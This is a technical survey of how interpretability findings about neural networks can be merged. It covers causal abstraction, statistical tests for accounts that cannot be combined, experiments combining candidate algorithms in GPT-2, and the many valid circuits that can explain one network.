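Gresele and colleagues consider cases such as medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. But researchers can run a network twice on the same input, with a different value of X each time, so they can measure the four shares directly. For networks, the method is most useful for checking published summaries against each other.

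### Models with different levels of detail

Two teams may describe the same part of a system at different levels of detail. One might have a single feature for French text, while the other has separate features for French questions and French statements. Their accounts then share no variable, even though they overlap.

Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, deal with this by mapping each detailed model into part of a coarser one. In their example, one model covers human hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarser model has only humans, predators, deer and squirrels. Mapping the first model into it leaves out the berry bushes. Mapping the second adds red deer to fallow deer and wolves to eagles.

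The mapping is consistent if intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. For example, a herd of 10 red and 20 fallow deer and a herd of 20 red and 10 fallow deer both become 30 deer. Both herds must then have the same effects on the other variables in the coarser model. If red deer affected squirrels much more than fallow deer did, no single number could describe the effect of having 30 deer.

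Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if several detailed models all map consistently into one coarser model, with none of their variables left out, the coarser model is a valid merger of them. The mapping from our first wildlife model leaves out the berry bushes, so we would have to remove them from that model before applying the theorem. As with ordinary marginals, the merger need not be unique. For example, neither wildlife model includes both humans and predators, so neither constrains how humans and predators are related. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the merger is unique if the detailed models together constrain every causal link and every common cause.

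Merging can still improve estimates of what the models share. In a simulation with 2,000 samples from the first model and 4,000 from the second, Schooltink and Zennaro estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The error, measured by a divergence that is 0 for a perfect estimate, was 0.34 with the first dataset, 0.77 with the second and 0.22 with both. They also used the combined data to estimate the joint distribution of predators and humans. No sample contained both of these variables, so an algorithm first had to fill in the values that each dataset lacked, and the estimate depends on that algorithm's assumptions.

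### Global and local explanations

A merged account is meant to be global, covering all the inputs of interest, while a local explanation covers one input or a small neighbourhood. Two recent results seem to conflict on which kind of explanation is easier.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose the model has d inputs between 0 and 1, and that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Rao proves that an explanation with error at most δ everywhere needs no more than on the order of

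(L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ)

bits. The proof divides the input space into a grid of small cubes and stores one output value for each. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this takes 10,000 cubes for four inputs and about 6.6 × 10²⁰ for sixteen.

This is an upper limit, and many functions need far less. Rao also states a similarly growing lower bound for every such function, but a constant function is a counterexample because one number describes it in any dimension. Some functions need very long descriptions, such as one where every cube contains a small bump that points up or down at random.

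Local explanations can be much shorter than global ones. Within a distance δ/L of a given input, the output changes by at most δ, so a single number is enough. Rao claims that the length grows only logarithmically for larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof omits the output values that the program would have to store. A local explanation still never has to be longer than a global one of the same accuracy, since any global explanation also works locally.

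Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Their explanations are sets of input features. The local score of a set is the probability that the model's prediction stays the same when we fix those features at their values in one input and draw the rest from a distribution. The global score is the average local score over all inputs. The task is to find a set that reaches a chosen score and has no smaller subset that also reaches it.

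When the distribution comes from a dataset, they prove this takes polynomial time for global explanations of any model whose predictions are fast to compute. For local explanations of neural networks, it is NP-hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) had already found that computing local and global explanations often differs in difficulty, for several simpler kinds of explanation and model.

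A small example shows where the difference comes from. Take a dataset of ten inputs with two features a and b. Seven inputs are 00 and one is 11, and the model answers "yes" to all of these. The other two are 01 and 10, and it answers "no" to both. The scores are:

| Features kept | Local score for 11 | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

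Suppose we require a score of at least 0.7. A natural method starts with all the features and removes them one at a time while the score stays above that threshold. With the local score, this method stops immediately, because removing either feature lowers the score to 0.5. It misses a smaller explanation, since removing both features gives 0.8. A method guaranteed to find a smaller explanation when one exists might have to try a huge number of combinations.

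The global score never falls when we keep more features. It equals the chance that two inputs with the same values for the kept features get the same prediction. Keeping more features divides the inputs into finer groups, which cannot lower that chance on average. So if removing any single feature takes the score below 0.7, removing several will too, which is why the simple method works. In the example, it removes one feature and correctly stops.

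The two results do not conflict because Rao bounds the length of an explanation, while Bassan and colleagues study the time needed to find one. They also define explanations differently. Rao's must reproduce the model's output, to within a set error, on every input. Bassan and colleagues look for sets of features that matter on average over a dataset, and these sets do not show how the features determine the output. For a network with 20 on/off inputs, such a set takes at most 20 bits to write down, while an exact description of an on/off output can take about a million bits. Researchers could therefore quickly find which features a merged account should include and still have no short description of what the network does with them.

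## Statistical tests for findings that cannot be merged

Researchers estimate frequencies from samples of inputs, so their accounts rarely agree exactly. One team may find a feature active on 49 percent of its inputs and another on 52 percent, even if both sampled from the same distribution. Before concluding that a collection of findings has no joint distribution, we need to know how large a conflict could arise by chance.

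### A test for three claims

Take three on/off features, each active half the time, and the claims from the three-region example: A equals B, B equals C, and A differs from C. At most two of these can hold on any one input, because the first two imply that A equals C. Averaging over inputs, every joint distribution satisfies

P(A = B) + P(B = C) + P(A ≠ C) ≤ 2.

This is another form of one of Kunjwal's four inequalities. If the three claims hold equally often, each can hold on at most 2/3 of inputs.

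Suppose each of the three teams finds that its claim holds on 70 percent of its inputs. The three frequencies sum to 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2 by 0.1. If each team draws n inputs independently, the standard error of one frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The variances of the three estimates add, so the standard error of the sum is √(3 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

| Inputs per region | Standard error of the sum | Excess in standard errors | Chance of such an excess if the true sum is 2 |
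|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.079 | 1.3 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 4.0 | about 1 in 30,000 |

The conflict could easily be due to chance with 100 inputs per region, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000. The excess becomes significant at the 5 percent level with about 170 inputs per region.

This calculation assumes that the researchers chose the inequality in advance. If they test all four and report the worst violation, they should divide the 5 percent significance level by four, which raises the threshold from 1.6 standard errors to 2.2. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. Neighbouring words in a text often activate the same features, so 1,000 words from 50 texts provide less evidence than 1,000 words that each come from a different text.

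### An index for any collection

The number of inequalities grows quickly with the number of features. Three on/off features studied in pairs give four inequalities, and four features studied in all six pairs give 32. With this many inequalities, it is easier to summarise the whole conflict in one number.

*Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* (Berrett and Samworth, 2022) defines such a number for datasets with gaps. Statisticians often want to know whether values are missing for reasons unrelated to the data. If they are, the records with each pattern of gaps follow a marginal of one joint distribution. A test can therefore check whether marginals estimated from separate samples have a joint distribution. Teams that record different features face the same problem.

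Their incompatibility index R is the smallest share ε for which every account i can be written as

Pᵢ = (1 − ε) × Qᵢ + ε × Tᵢ,

where the Qᵢ are marginals of a single joint distribution and the Tᵢ are any distributions at all. R is 0 exactly when the accounts have a joint. It is 1 when every row over all the variables contradicts some account, as in the three-region example.

A linear program computes R. It gives each possible joint row x a weight b(x) of at least 0 and makes the total weight as large as possible, subject to one condition for each account i and each of its rows r:

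sum of b(x) over all joint rows x that extend r ≤ Pᵢ(r).

R is 1 minus the largest total. This program has as many unknowns as the one that searches for an exact joint distribution, but it always has a solution.

In the 70 percent example, every row over A, B and C breaks at least one claim. Each of the three accounts gives a probability of 0.3 to the rows that break its claim, so the total weight cannot exceed 0.9. A weight of 0.15 on each of 000, 111, 001, 110, 011 and 100 reaches this limit. The index is therefore 0.1, the same as the excess in the inequality. Subtracting these weights from the accounts leaves the three-region contradiction, with a weight of 0.1.

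Physicists already had this measure for marginals that agree exactly wherever they overlap. Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield call it the contextual fraction in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality* (2017). For each inequality that every joint distribution must satisfy, they divide the violation by the largest violation that any accounts could produce. The contextual fraction equals the largest of these ratios. A second linear program finds the inequality with the largest ratio, and researchers can use it to see which findings conflict.

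*Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* (2019) points out that accounts can violate only one inequality at a time on a loop of on/off features. If a loop has n claims of the form "equal" or "different" that cannot all hold together, their frequencies can add up to at most n − 1 in a merged account. The index is the amount by which the observed sum exceeds that limit. In a loop of ten, each claim can hold on 90 percent of inputs without conflict. If each holds on 93 percent, the index is 0.3.

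Abramsky and colleagues also prove that grouping a variable's values, or leaving out variables, never increases the contextual fraction. Recording a real-valued activation as "on" or "off" can therefore hide a conflict but cannot create one. Berrett and Samworth give an example of three normally distributed variables with pairwise correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, which have no joint distribution. If we call a variable "on" when it is above its mean, two pairs agree 75 percent of the time and the third differs 75 percent of the time, so the index is 0.25. If "on" means more than two standard deviations above the mean, the three on/off tables do have a joint distribution. This is because when one of two variables with a correlation of 0.71 is on, the other is on only about a third of the time.

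Berrett and Samworth divide the range of each real-valued variable into intervals to keep more detail. *Continuous-variable nonlocality and contextuality* (2019) extends the contextual fraction directly to real values, but this requires an infinite linear program.

### Thresholds for the index

The index of a sample is usually above 0 even when a joint exists, so a test needs a threshold. Let account i have kᵢ possible rows and nᵢ inputs. Berrett and Samworth prove that if the accounts have a joint, the index of the sample reaches

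C(α) = ½ × (sum of √((kᵢ − 1)/nᵢ)) + √(½ × ln(1/α) × (sum of 1/nᵢ))

with a probability of at most α. This holds for any schema and any sample size. If the true index is at least C(α) + C(β), the test detects the conflict with a probability of at least 1 − β.

This generality requires a high threshold. For three pairs of on/off features and α = 5 percent, the threshold is 0.47 with 100 inputs per region and 0.15 with 1,000. An index of 0.1 would not pass even with 1,000 inputs per region, although it equals four standard errors in the simple test. It would need about 2,200 inputs per region to pass, and guaranteeing a 95 percent chance of detecting a true index of 0.1 would take about 8,900. A second threshold in the paper grows more slowly with the number of values, but its constants are very large. For on/off features, it stays above 1, the highest possible index, until each region has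 about 500,000 inputs.

A simulated threshold is more practical. The linear program also produces the marginals Qᵢ, which are the closest mergeable version of the accounts. In the 70 percent example, each claim holds on 2/3 of inputs under these marginals. The researcher draws artificial samples from the Qᵢ, of the same size as the real ones, and computes the index of each. With 99 artificial samples and a 5 percent level, the test rejects mergeability if at most four have an index at least as large as the real one.

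Berrett and Samworth tried this on simulated data with three pairs of variables and 200 observations of each pair. The test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent. It also detected conflicts more often than an older test by Fuchs, even though Fuchs's test used 200 additional complete records.

### Reading the result

If the test rejects the null hypothesis, chance is unlikely to have caused the conflict. The remaining explanations are that the studies used different input distributions or that a variable changed its meaning between them. If the schema is acyclic, researchers can skip the index and compare the accounts in pairs with standard two-sample tests, correcting for the number of comparisons.

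Failing to reject shows much less than rejecting does. Berrett and Samworth prove that if the marginals are consistent with some joint distribution, no test can detect that the samples came from different populations. For example, if each of the three claims holds on 60 percent of inputs, the sum is 1.8 and the index is 0, even if the three teams studied regions with no inputs in common.

Recording an extra variable in every study can expose a hidden conflict. If this variable has the same distribution in all the accounts, the overall index is the average of the indices for its values. Suppose half of each team's texts are French and half are English, and each feature is active half the time in both languages. If each claim holds on 80 percent of French texts and 50 percent of English ones, the index is 0.4 for French and 0 for English, and the overall index is 0.2. If the teams don't record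 the language, they find that each claim holds on 65 percent of texts. These frequencies add up to only 1.95, so the index is 0.

The index also rises when two teams disagree about a feature that both of them measured. If A is active on 50 percent of one team's inputs and 60 percent of the other's, a joint can have a weight of at most 0.5 on rows where A is active and 0.4 on rows where it is not. The total is at most 0.9, so the index is at least 0.1, as high as for the loop of claims at 70 percent. *Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments* (Vallée, Emeriau and colleagues, 2023) separates the two cases with a signalling fraction, which has the same definition as the index except that the Qᵢ only have to agree on the variables they share. The signalling fraction is 0 for the loop and at least 0.1 for the disagreement about A.

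Vallée and colleagues also prove a limit on how much errors in the accounts can change the contextual fraction. If each account changes by at most ε in total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities), the contextual fraction changes by at most ε times the number of accounts. For example, if three accounts each change by at most 0.01, the fraction changes by at most 0.03.

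Another of their bounds applies when a hidden state fixes every outcome, as a network's input does. If all the teams sample from the same distribution, the index cannot exceed the share of inputs on which some feature's value depends on which team records it. A true index of 0.1 would therefore mean that, on at least 10 percent of inputs, the teams' versions of at least one feature differ.

An index of 0 does not show how close a collection is to being impossible to merge. The index is 0 for three claims that each hold on 50 percent of inputs, and also for three that each hold on 66 percent, just below the limit. Kujala and Dzhafarov propose a measure of conflict that has a counterpart for collections that can be merged (*Measures of Contextuality and Noncontextuality*, 2019). They could not find one for the contextual fraction.

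### How often random accounts have a joint

Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On Random Classical Marginal Problems with Applications to Quantum Information Theory*, ask how often randomly chosen accounts that agree in pairs have a joint distribution. Each feature is either on or off, and all are active equally often. For each pair of features in the schema, they choose the probability that both are active by drawing uniformly from its possible range.

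| Schema | Features active half the time | Features active a quarter of the time or less |
|---|---|---|
| Path or tree | 100% | 100% |
| Triangle | 33% | 50% |
| 4-cycle | 67% | 83% |
| 5-cycle | 87% | 96% |
| All six pairs of four features | 4.4% | 14% |

When the three features in a triangle are each active half the time, each account is determined by one number between 0 and 1, the frequency with which its two features agree. The three accounts therefore correspond to a point in a cube. Each of the four inequalities cuts off one corner with 1/6 of the cube's volume, so the share with a joint distribution is 1/3. For a loop of n features, this share is 1 − 2ⁿ⁻¹/n!, which is 99.99 percent for ten features.

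These percentages show how much the pairwise check leaves undecided on each schema. They do not estimate how often real findings merge, because real accounts are not uniformly random, and exact marginals from one distribution of inputs always have a joint. On a long loop, accounts fail to merge only if nearly all of them describe strong relations between features. When teams have studied every pair in a small group of features, pairwise agreement is very weak evidence of a joint, and the full test is most worthwhile.

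### Repairing a set of claims

Many findings are available only as sentences. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) addresses how to keep as many claims as possible from an inconsistent set.

The QXR method uses a language model to check whether a group of claims is consistent. It first looks for a minimal conflict, which is a group of claims that cannot all be true but could be if any one were removed. To find one, it splits the claims in half and checks each half. If neither half is inconsistent alone, the conflict must involve both, so QXR shrinks one half while keeping the other fixed, then does the reverse. Next it deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from every conflict found so far. It repeats the process until the remaining claims pass the model's consistency check.

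If the model's judgements were perfect, finding a conflict between k of N claims would take on the order of k × log N questions. Comparing 30 claims in pairs takes 435 questions and still misses any conflict that appears only when three or more claims are considered together.

He and colleagues compared QXR with asking the model once for the largest consistent subset. One benchmark, built from the VitaminC dataset, has sets of 24 to 32 claims with two to six planted contradictions. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57 percent of the claims it should have kept when asked once, and 97 percent with QXR. The other six models also improved with QXR. On a benchmark built from the FEVER dataset, QXR lowered Claude Opus 4.6's figure from 98 to 96 percent.

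Each planted contradiction in the VitaminC benchmark is between two claims, so a pairwise check could have found it. The large gains there show that QXR deletes fewer claims unnecessarily, but not that a language model would notice three claims that conflict only when taken together.

Deletion can also be the wrong repair for interpretability findings. In the three-region example, it would discard a correct finding, even though stating each claim's region would resolve the conflict. He and colleagues warn that consistent claims can still be false and that deletion may suppress valid evidence. They suggest weighting claims so that the method is more likely to delete the less reliable ones. For interpretability findings, the weights could depend on sample size.

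### Auditing neighbouring explanations

In *SEAM*, N'guessan and Kim (2026) revise explanations instead of deleting them. SEAM audits scientific models that describe different regions of a system, such as neighbouring stretches of a river. Each region's record has three main channels: the predicted state, the assumed physics and the sensor readings. The audit subtracts neighbouring records where their regions overlap to show how much they disagree and in which channel.

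The audit then tests possible causes of the disagreement. Each hypothesis permits certain revisions, and the audit rejects it if no permitted revision removes the whole disagreement. Suppose two regional models predict the same water level at their border, but one record has a gauge reading of 5 metres there and the other has 7. The hypothesis that a sensor has drifted permits changes to the readings, and a change of 2 metres removes the disagreement. The hypothesis that one model omits some physics permits changes only to the assumed physics. The audit rejects this hypothesis because those changes leave the readings as they are.

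N'guessan and Kim report nineteen experiments on simulated physical systems and data on traffic, rivers, air quality and electric power. SEAM found incompatible explanations even where the regional predictions were accurate. However, it scores only direct disagreement between neighbours. If the three teams' records listed how often each feature is active, SEAM would give them a score of 0, because each pair of teams agrees on the feature they share. SEAM can help diagnose a disagreement between two accounts, but it cannot replace the incompatibility index on a cyclic schema.

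Nobody seems to have applied any of these methods to a network's internal activations. SEAM comes closest. Some of its experiments monitor a Fourier neural operator, a network that learns to solve physical equations, but its audit uses records built from the operator's output. Berrett and Samworth's test would need little adaptation, since it takes only a table of counts from each region, and their R package, MCARtest, implements it. The test would require interpretability studies to report how often each combination of their features occurred and how many independent texts they sampled.

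## Experiments that combine causal accounts of small networks

A few experiments have merged accounts of a network's inner workings and measured how well the merged account predicts the effects of interventions. The most direct one, by Pîslar and colleagues, uses tasks with so few inputs that a computer can test every pair of them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. The task has 1,000 possible inputs, and the network learned to add perfectly.

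### Candidate algorithms for addition

Pîslar and colleagues considered seven algorithms, each with one intermediate quantity P:

| P | What the network would have done so far |
|---|---|
| x, y or z | added nothing |
| x + y, y + z or x + z | added two of the numbers |
| x + y + z | added all three |

To find where a layer might hold P, they used a method called distributed alignment search. It picks k directions in the layer's activations and swaps only the part that lies along them. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the swap replaces h_b with

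h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b),

where the columns of R are the k directions, all at right angles to one another. The method compares the network's output after the swap with the algorithm's prediction, then adjusts R to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay fixed. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy. Results were similar with 64, 128 and 256 directions.

Up to layer 4, the search could find x, y and z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, the search could find only the complete sum. Between these layers, x, y, z and the three partial sums were only partly accurate. The most accurate partial sum was x + y, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it gets to y.

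The complete sum passed the test at every layer, but this shows very little. The swap only has to copy enough of the source's activations to make the network give the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this algorithm the trivial model.

They concluded that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs. The intermediate scores alone don't establish this, because a layer that held a mixture of several quantities on every input could also produce such scores.

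### Giving each input its own algorithm

A combined model divides the inputs into cells and assigns one algorithm to each cell. For each input, the assigned algorithm's intermediate quantity has its usual value, and those of the other algorithms are blank. For example, a network that adds x, y and z might compute x + y first when x is at most 3, compute y + z first when x is 4, 5 or 6, and add all three at once when x is larger.

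The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Its faithfulness is the accuracy every cell has to reach. Assigning all inputs to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. Assigning them all to x + y gives a strength of 1, but many swaps fail in a middle layer.

To choose the cells, Pîslar and colleagues draw a graph for each candidate algorithm, with a point for each input. The line between two inputs has weight 1 if the swaps in both directions succeed, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The accuracy on a set of inputs is the average weight over all pairs in the set. A greedy procedure then forms cells whose accuracy is at least λ:

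1. For each candidate, sort the unassigned inputs by how well they are connected in its graph.
2. Go down the list and add inputs to a set as long as its accuracy stays at λ or above.
3. Make the largest of these sets a cell, and assign it to its candidate.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no candidate can take any more. The trivial model gets the rest.

Their worked example has eight inputs, two candidates and λ = 0.4. The procedure starts with the candidate that has the higher overall accuracy, 8/28 or about 0.29. Sorted by their connections, the inputs are 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8 and 6. The procedure then takes inputs 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2, which have an accuracy of 0.45, and leaves out 3. The second candidate has no successful swaps among the remaining inputs 3, 6 and 8, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model. The strength is 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

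The procedure is fast, but it may miss larger cells. When λ is 1, every pair in a cell must have weight 1, and finding the largest such set is NP-hard.

For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues combined candidate algorithms at layer 7. With λ between 0.9 and 1, the combinations covered more inputs than any of their component algorithms did alone. At 0.8, single algorithms covered just as many.

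### Coverage on the Boolean task

The second task was to evaluate expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)". Each input specifies the values of X and Y, the connective ("and" or "or"), and whether "not" appears in each of three places, which gives 2⁶ = 64 inputs. The network might work from the inside out, or it might first move the outer "not" inward, using the rule that "not (P and Q)" equals "(not P) or (not Q)".

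The candidate quantities include U, X′ and V. U records whether a "not" comes directly before X. X′ is the value of X after applying that "not". V is the value of X′ after also applying the outer "not", if there is one. At layer 10, single candidates covered at most 50 percent of the inputs with full faithfulness. One combination that included X′ covered 75 percent, and the combination of U and V covered 88 percent.

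As a baseline for these figures, suppose the search had picked a location that plays no part in the computation. On the 32 inputs without a "not" before X, U always has the same value, so the algorithm predicts that swaps among these inputs change nothing, and the unused location passes every test. X′ is true on 16 of the other 32 inputs, and the unused location passes every test for X′ on those too. Two candidates can therefore cover 75 percent of the inputs even when the location is unused.

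| Candidates | Coverage found at full faithfulness | Coverage possible with unused locations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% or less | 50% |
| X′ with U or X | 75% | 75% |
| U with V | 88% | 75% |

The last column assumes one cell per candidate. Only the 88 percent is clearly more than an unused location could achieve. Other evidence also indicates that the locations matter, since each candidate on its own covered all 64 inputs at λ = 0.8, while an unused location would pass only 75 percent of all swaps for these quantities. But the rise from 50 to 75 percent is weak evidence that the network switches between algorithms. The addition task is a harder test, because an unused location could cover only 10 percent of its inputs with one candidate.

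### Swaps between cells

No input lies in two cells, so a combined model never gives the same input two descriptions that could conflict. However, as with two teams' lists of swaps, this does not determine what happens when the base comes from one cell and the source from another.

Pîslar and colleagues average each cell's accuracy over pairs inside that cell and report no score for swaps between cells, which leaves out most of the swaps. With U and V, 56 of the 64 inputs are in cells, and neither candidate can cover more than half of the inputs, so at most 38 percent of the swaps between different inputs are inside a cell.

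The definition of a combined model doesn't fill this gap. Suppose the base has x = 2 and the source has x = 5 in the example where x determines the order of addition. The base uses x + y, but x + y is blank on the source, so the model predicts no output. The model does predict that copying y + z into this base has no effect, because the base doesn't use y + z. That prediction could easily be false, because separate searches found the two locations in the same layer and nothing prevents their directions from overlapping.

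The combined model is therefore a set of regional accounts with a rule for choosing between them. It has not been shown to be a single causal account of the network.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, did compare swaps within and between cells, or groups of inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each of the three parts is true half the time. When they tested the hypothesis that a certain location holds the final answer, about 78 percent of swaps succeeded. The inputs fell into two cells according to whether "o₁ and o₂" is true, and accuracy was high for swaps within a cell and low for swaps between the two.

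The location actually holds o₃. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer equals o₃, so copying o₃ looks the same as copying the answer. When "o₁ and o₂" is true, the answer is true no matter what is copied. A location that held exactly o₃ would pass every swap within each cell and 81 percent of swaps overall, close to the measured figure. A score based only on swaps within cells would therefore make a false hypothesis look correct on every input.

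Li and colleagues also used the failures between cells to correct the hypothesis. They replaced the final answer with two variables, one for "o₁ and o₂" and one for o₃, then repeated the procedure on the first variable. This way they recovered the network's whole computation and could tell it apart from the equivalent formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)".

They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, at a location meant to hold the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3 percent of swaps succeeded on test data, but accuracy was about 98 percent for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping Chicago for London should leave the answer as "English", so the high accuracy within each group does not show that the location holds the language.

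### Mechanisms that act together

Algorithms can also be combined without dividing the inputs into cells. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea". Earlier studies had concluded that a model finds the answer by its position in the list. Some of the strongest evidence for this came from lists of only two or three items.

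To separate the possible mechanisms, they copied activations from a run on a different list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The first list then gives three possible answers:

- **Positional:** the model looks up the second item and answers "jam".
- **Lexical:** it looks up Ann and answers "ale".
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer to the word "pie" and answers "pie".

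In lists of 20 items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. The earlier account therefore described short lists correctly but did not hold in general.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues merged the three mechanisms by adding them. The score for item i is

Yᵢ = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term.

The positional term is a bell curve centred on the position that the copied activations indicate, and the curve is wider when that position is in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms raises the score of a single item. The researchers fitted the weights to the average results of 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of three positions, holding some combinations back for testing.

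The merged model scored 0.95 on one task in Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means identical distributions. A model using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for guessing uniformly. Without its positional term, the merged model scored about 0.67. The three positions could vary freely, so the test included swaps between early and late items, which separate cells would have left out. The score is based on averages over many swaps, so it doesn't show that the model predicts each one.

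All three mechanisms can influence the answer to a single question. If GPT-2 also mixes several partial sums on each input, a combined model that assigns one algorithm to each input has the wrong form for the middle layers, no matter how well its cells score.

### Many valid accounts of one network

Cells and weights both assume that researchers have already chosen an account of each mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many accounts pass the usual tests on one network. They trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of k neurons to compute logic gates such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The networks were small enough to search extensively for explanations, and the researchers used two strategies:

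- **Circuit first:** List the subnetworks and run each on its own, with everything else removed. Keep those that always give the right answer. Then look for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the gate's values match the neuron's activity.
- **Algorithm first:** List formulas that are equivalent to the target gate. For each one, look for neurons that hold its intermediate values, and keep the matches that have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent.

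In one XOR network with k = 3, the researchers found 85 perfect circuits with the first strategy, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They found 159 perfect matches with the second, although they tried only two formulas. They count two explanations as incompatible if both describe the same behaviour by the same strategy but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

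Larger networks had many more explanations. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number grew from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 percent did under the second. The first strategy's counts are low estimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits and allowed only one neuron per gate.

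Changing the training did not solve the problem. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. Training with noisy inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

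### Why so many accounts pass

The list of all 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit shows where some of the large numbers come from. In one interpretation, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both" and the other computes "neither". If neither input is 1, they are not both 1, so the "neither" neuron is never 1 while the "not both" neuron is 0. Only three of the four combinations of their values occur.

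A neuron in the next layer receives these two values. Its activity fits both "it copies the first value" and "it is 1 if either value is 1". These descriptions differ only when the first value is 0 and the second is 1, which never occurs on ordinary inputs. An intervention that set the two neurons separately could distinguish the descriptions, but the test of the circuit's interpretations uses only ordinary inputs.

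The same neuron also has three levels of activity: highest when the inputs differ, lower when both are 0, and lowest when both are 1. It computes XOR if the cutoff for counting it as active falls between the top two levels, and "not both" if the cutoff falls between the bottom two. One team could therefore report that the network has already computed XOR at this point, and another that it has not. A table of the neuron's activity on each input would resolve the disagreement, because both findings can be derived from it.

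Some differences are only a matter of naming. The algorithm-first search found four formulas in this network. Two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron represents a value such as "both" or its negation. Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude such variants, so their totals overstate how many explanations differ in substance. But other differences are real. For example, either of two neurons could hold the value of "A or B" in the same formula and pass every swap.

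A more flexible search makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the search may transform the activations in arbitrarily complicated ways. The paper also reports matching an algorithm for indirect object identification with 100 percent accuracy to language models that had random weights and could not do the task. Pîslar and colleagues avoid this extreme because their search only rotates the activations. High accuracy is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if the search was suitably restricted, and two teams that restrict it differently can reach different accounts.

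### When two teams choose different accounts

Two teams that study one network on different input regions may report different circuits even if the network works the same way in both. This can happen when many accounts are valid in each region and the teams choose different ones. If each team picked one of the 159 matches at random, they would agree less than 1 percent of the time, even on the same inputs.

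The teams can check this by testing each account on the other team's region. If both accounts pass in both regions, the clash comes only from the teams' choices. If an account passes in just one region, the network may well work differently in the two regions. The test should include swaps between the regions, for the same reason as with cells.

Several later studies suggest that language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that both perform indirect object identification perfectly but share only 4.1 percent of their connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of non-uniqueness in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

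In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave models questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone often changed a model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. When copying all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff for lower confidence after seeing some of the results.

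Accounts that pass the same test can still differ elsewhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the result of Méloux and colleagues and finds that the alternative circuits it identifies are not functionally interchangeable. Further tests can therefore eliminate some candidates. Simplicity may not be enough to choose among the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so neither is simpler.

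Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some non-uniqueness is unavoidable, because one circuit has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction. Either view is reasonable for a single account. But teams that want to merge their accounts cannot each choose any valid one, because the accounts have to use the same variables.

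If every team published all the valid accounts it found, others could choose compatible ones. But choosing one account per region so that they all agree resembles 3-colouring a graph, with regions as the points and accounts as the colours, so it may be hard when there are many regions.

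## Measurements of circuits found on different prompts

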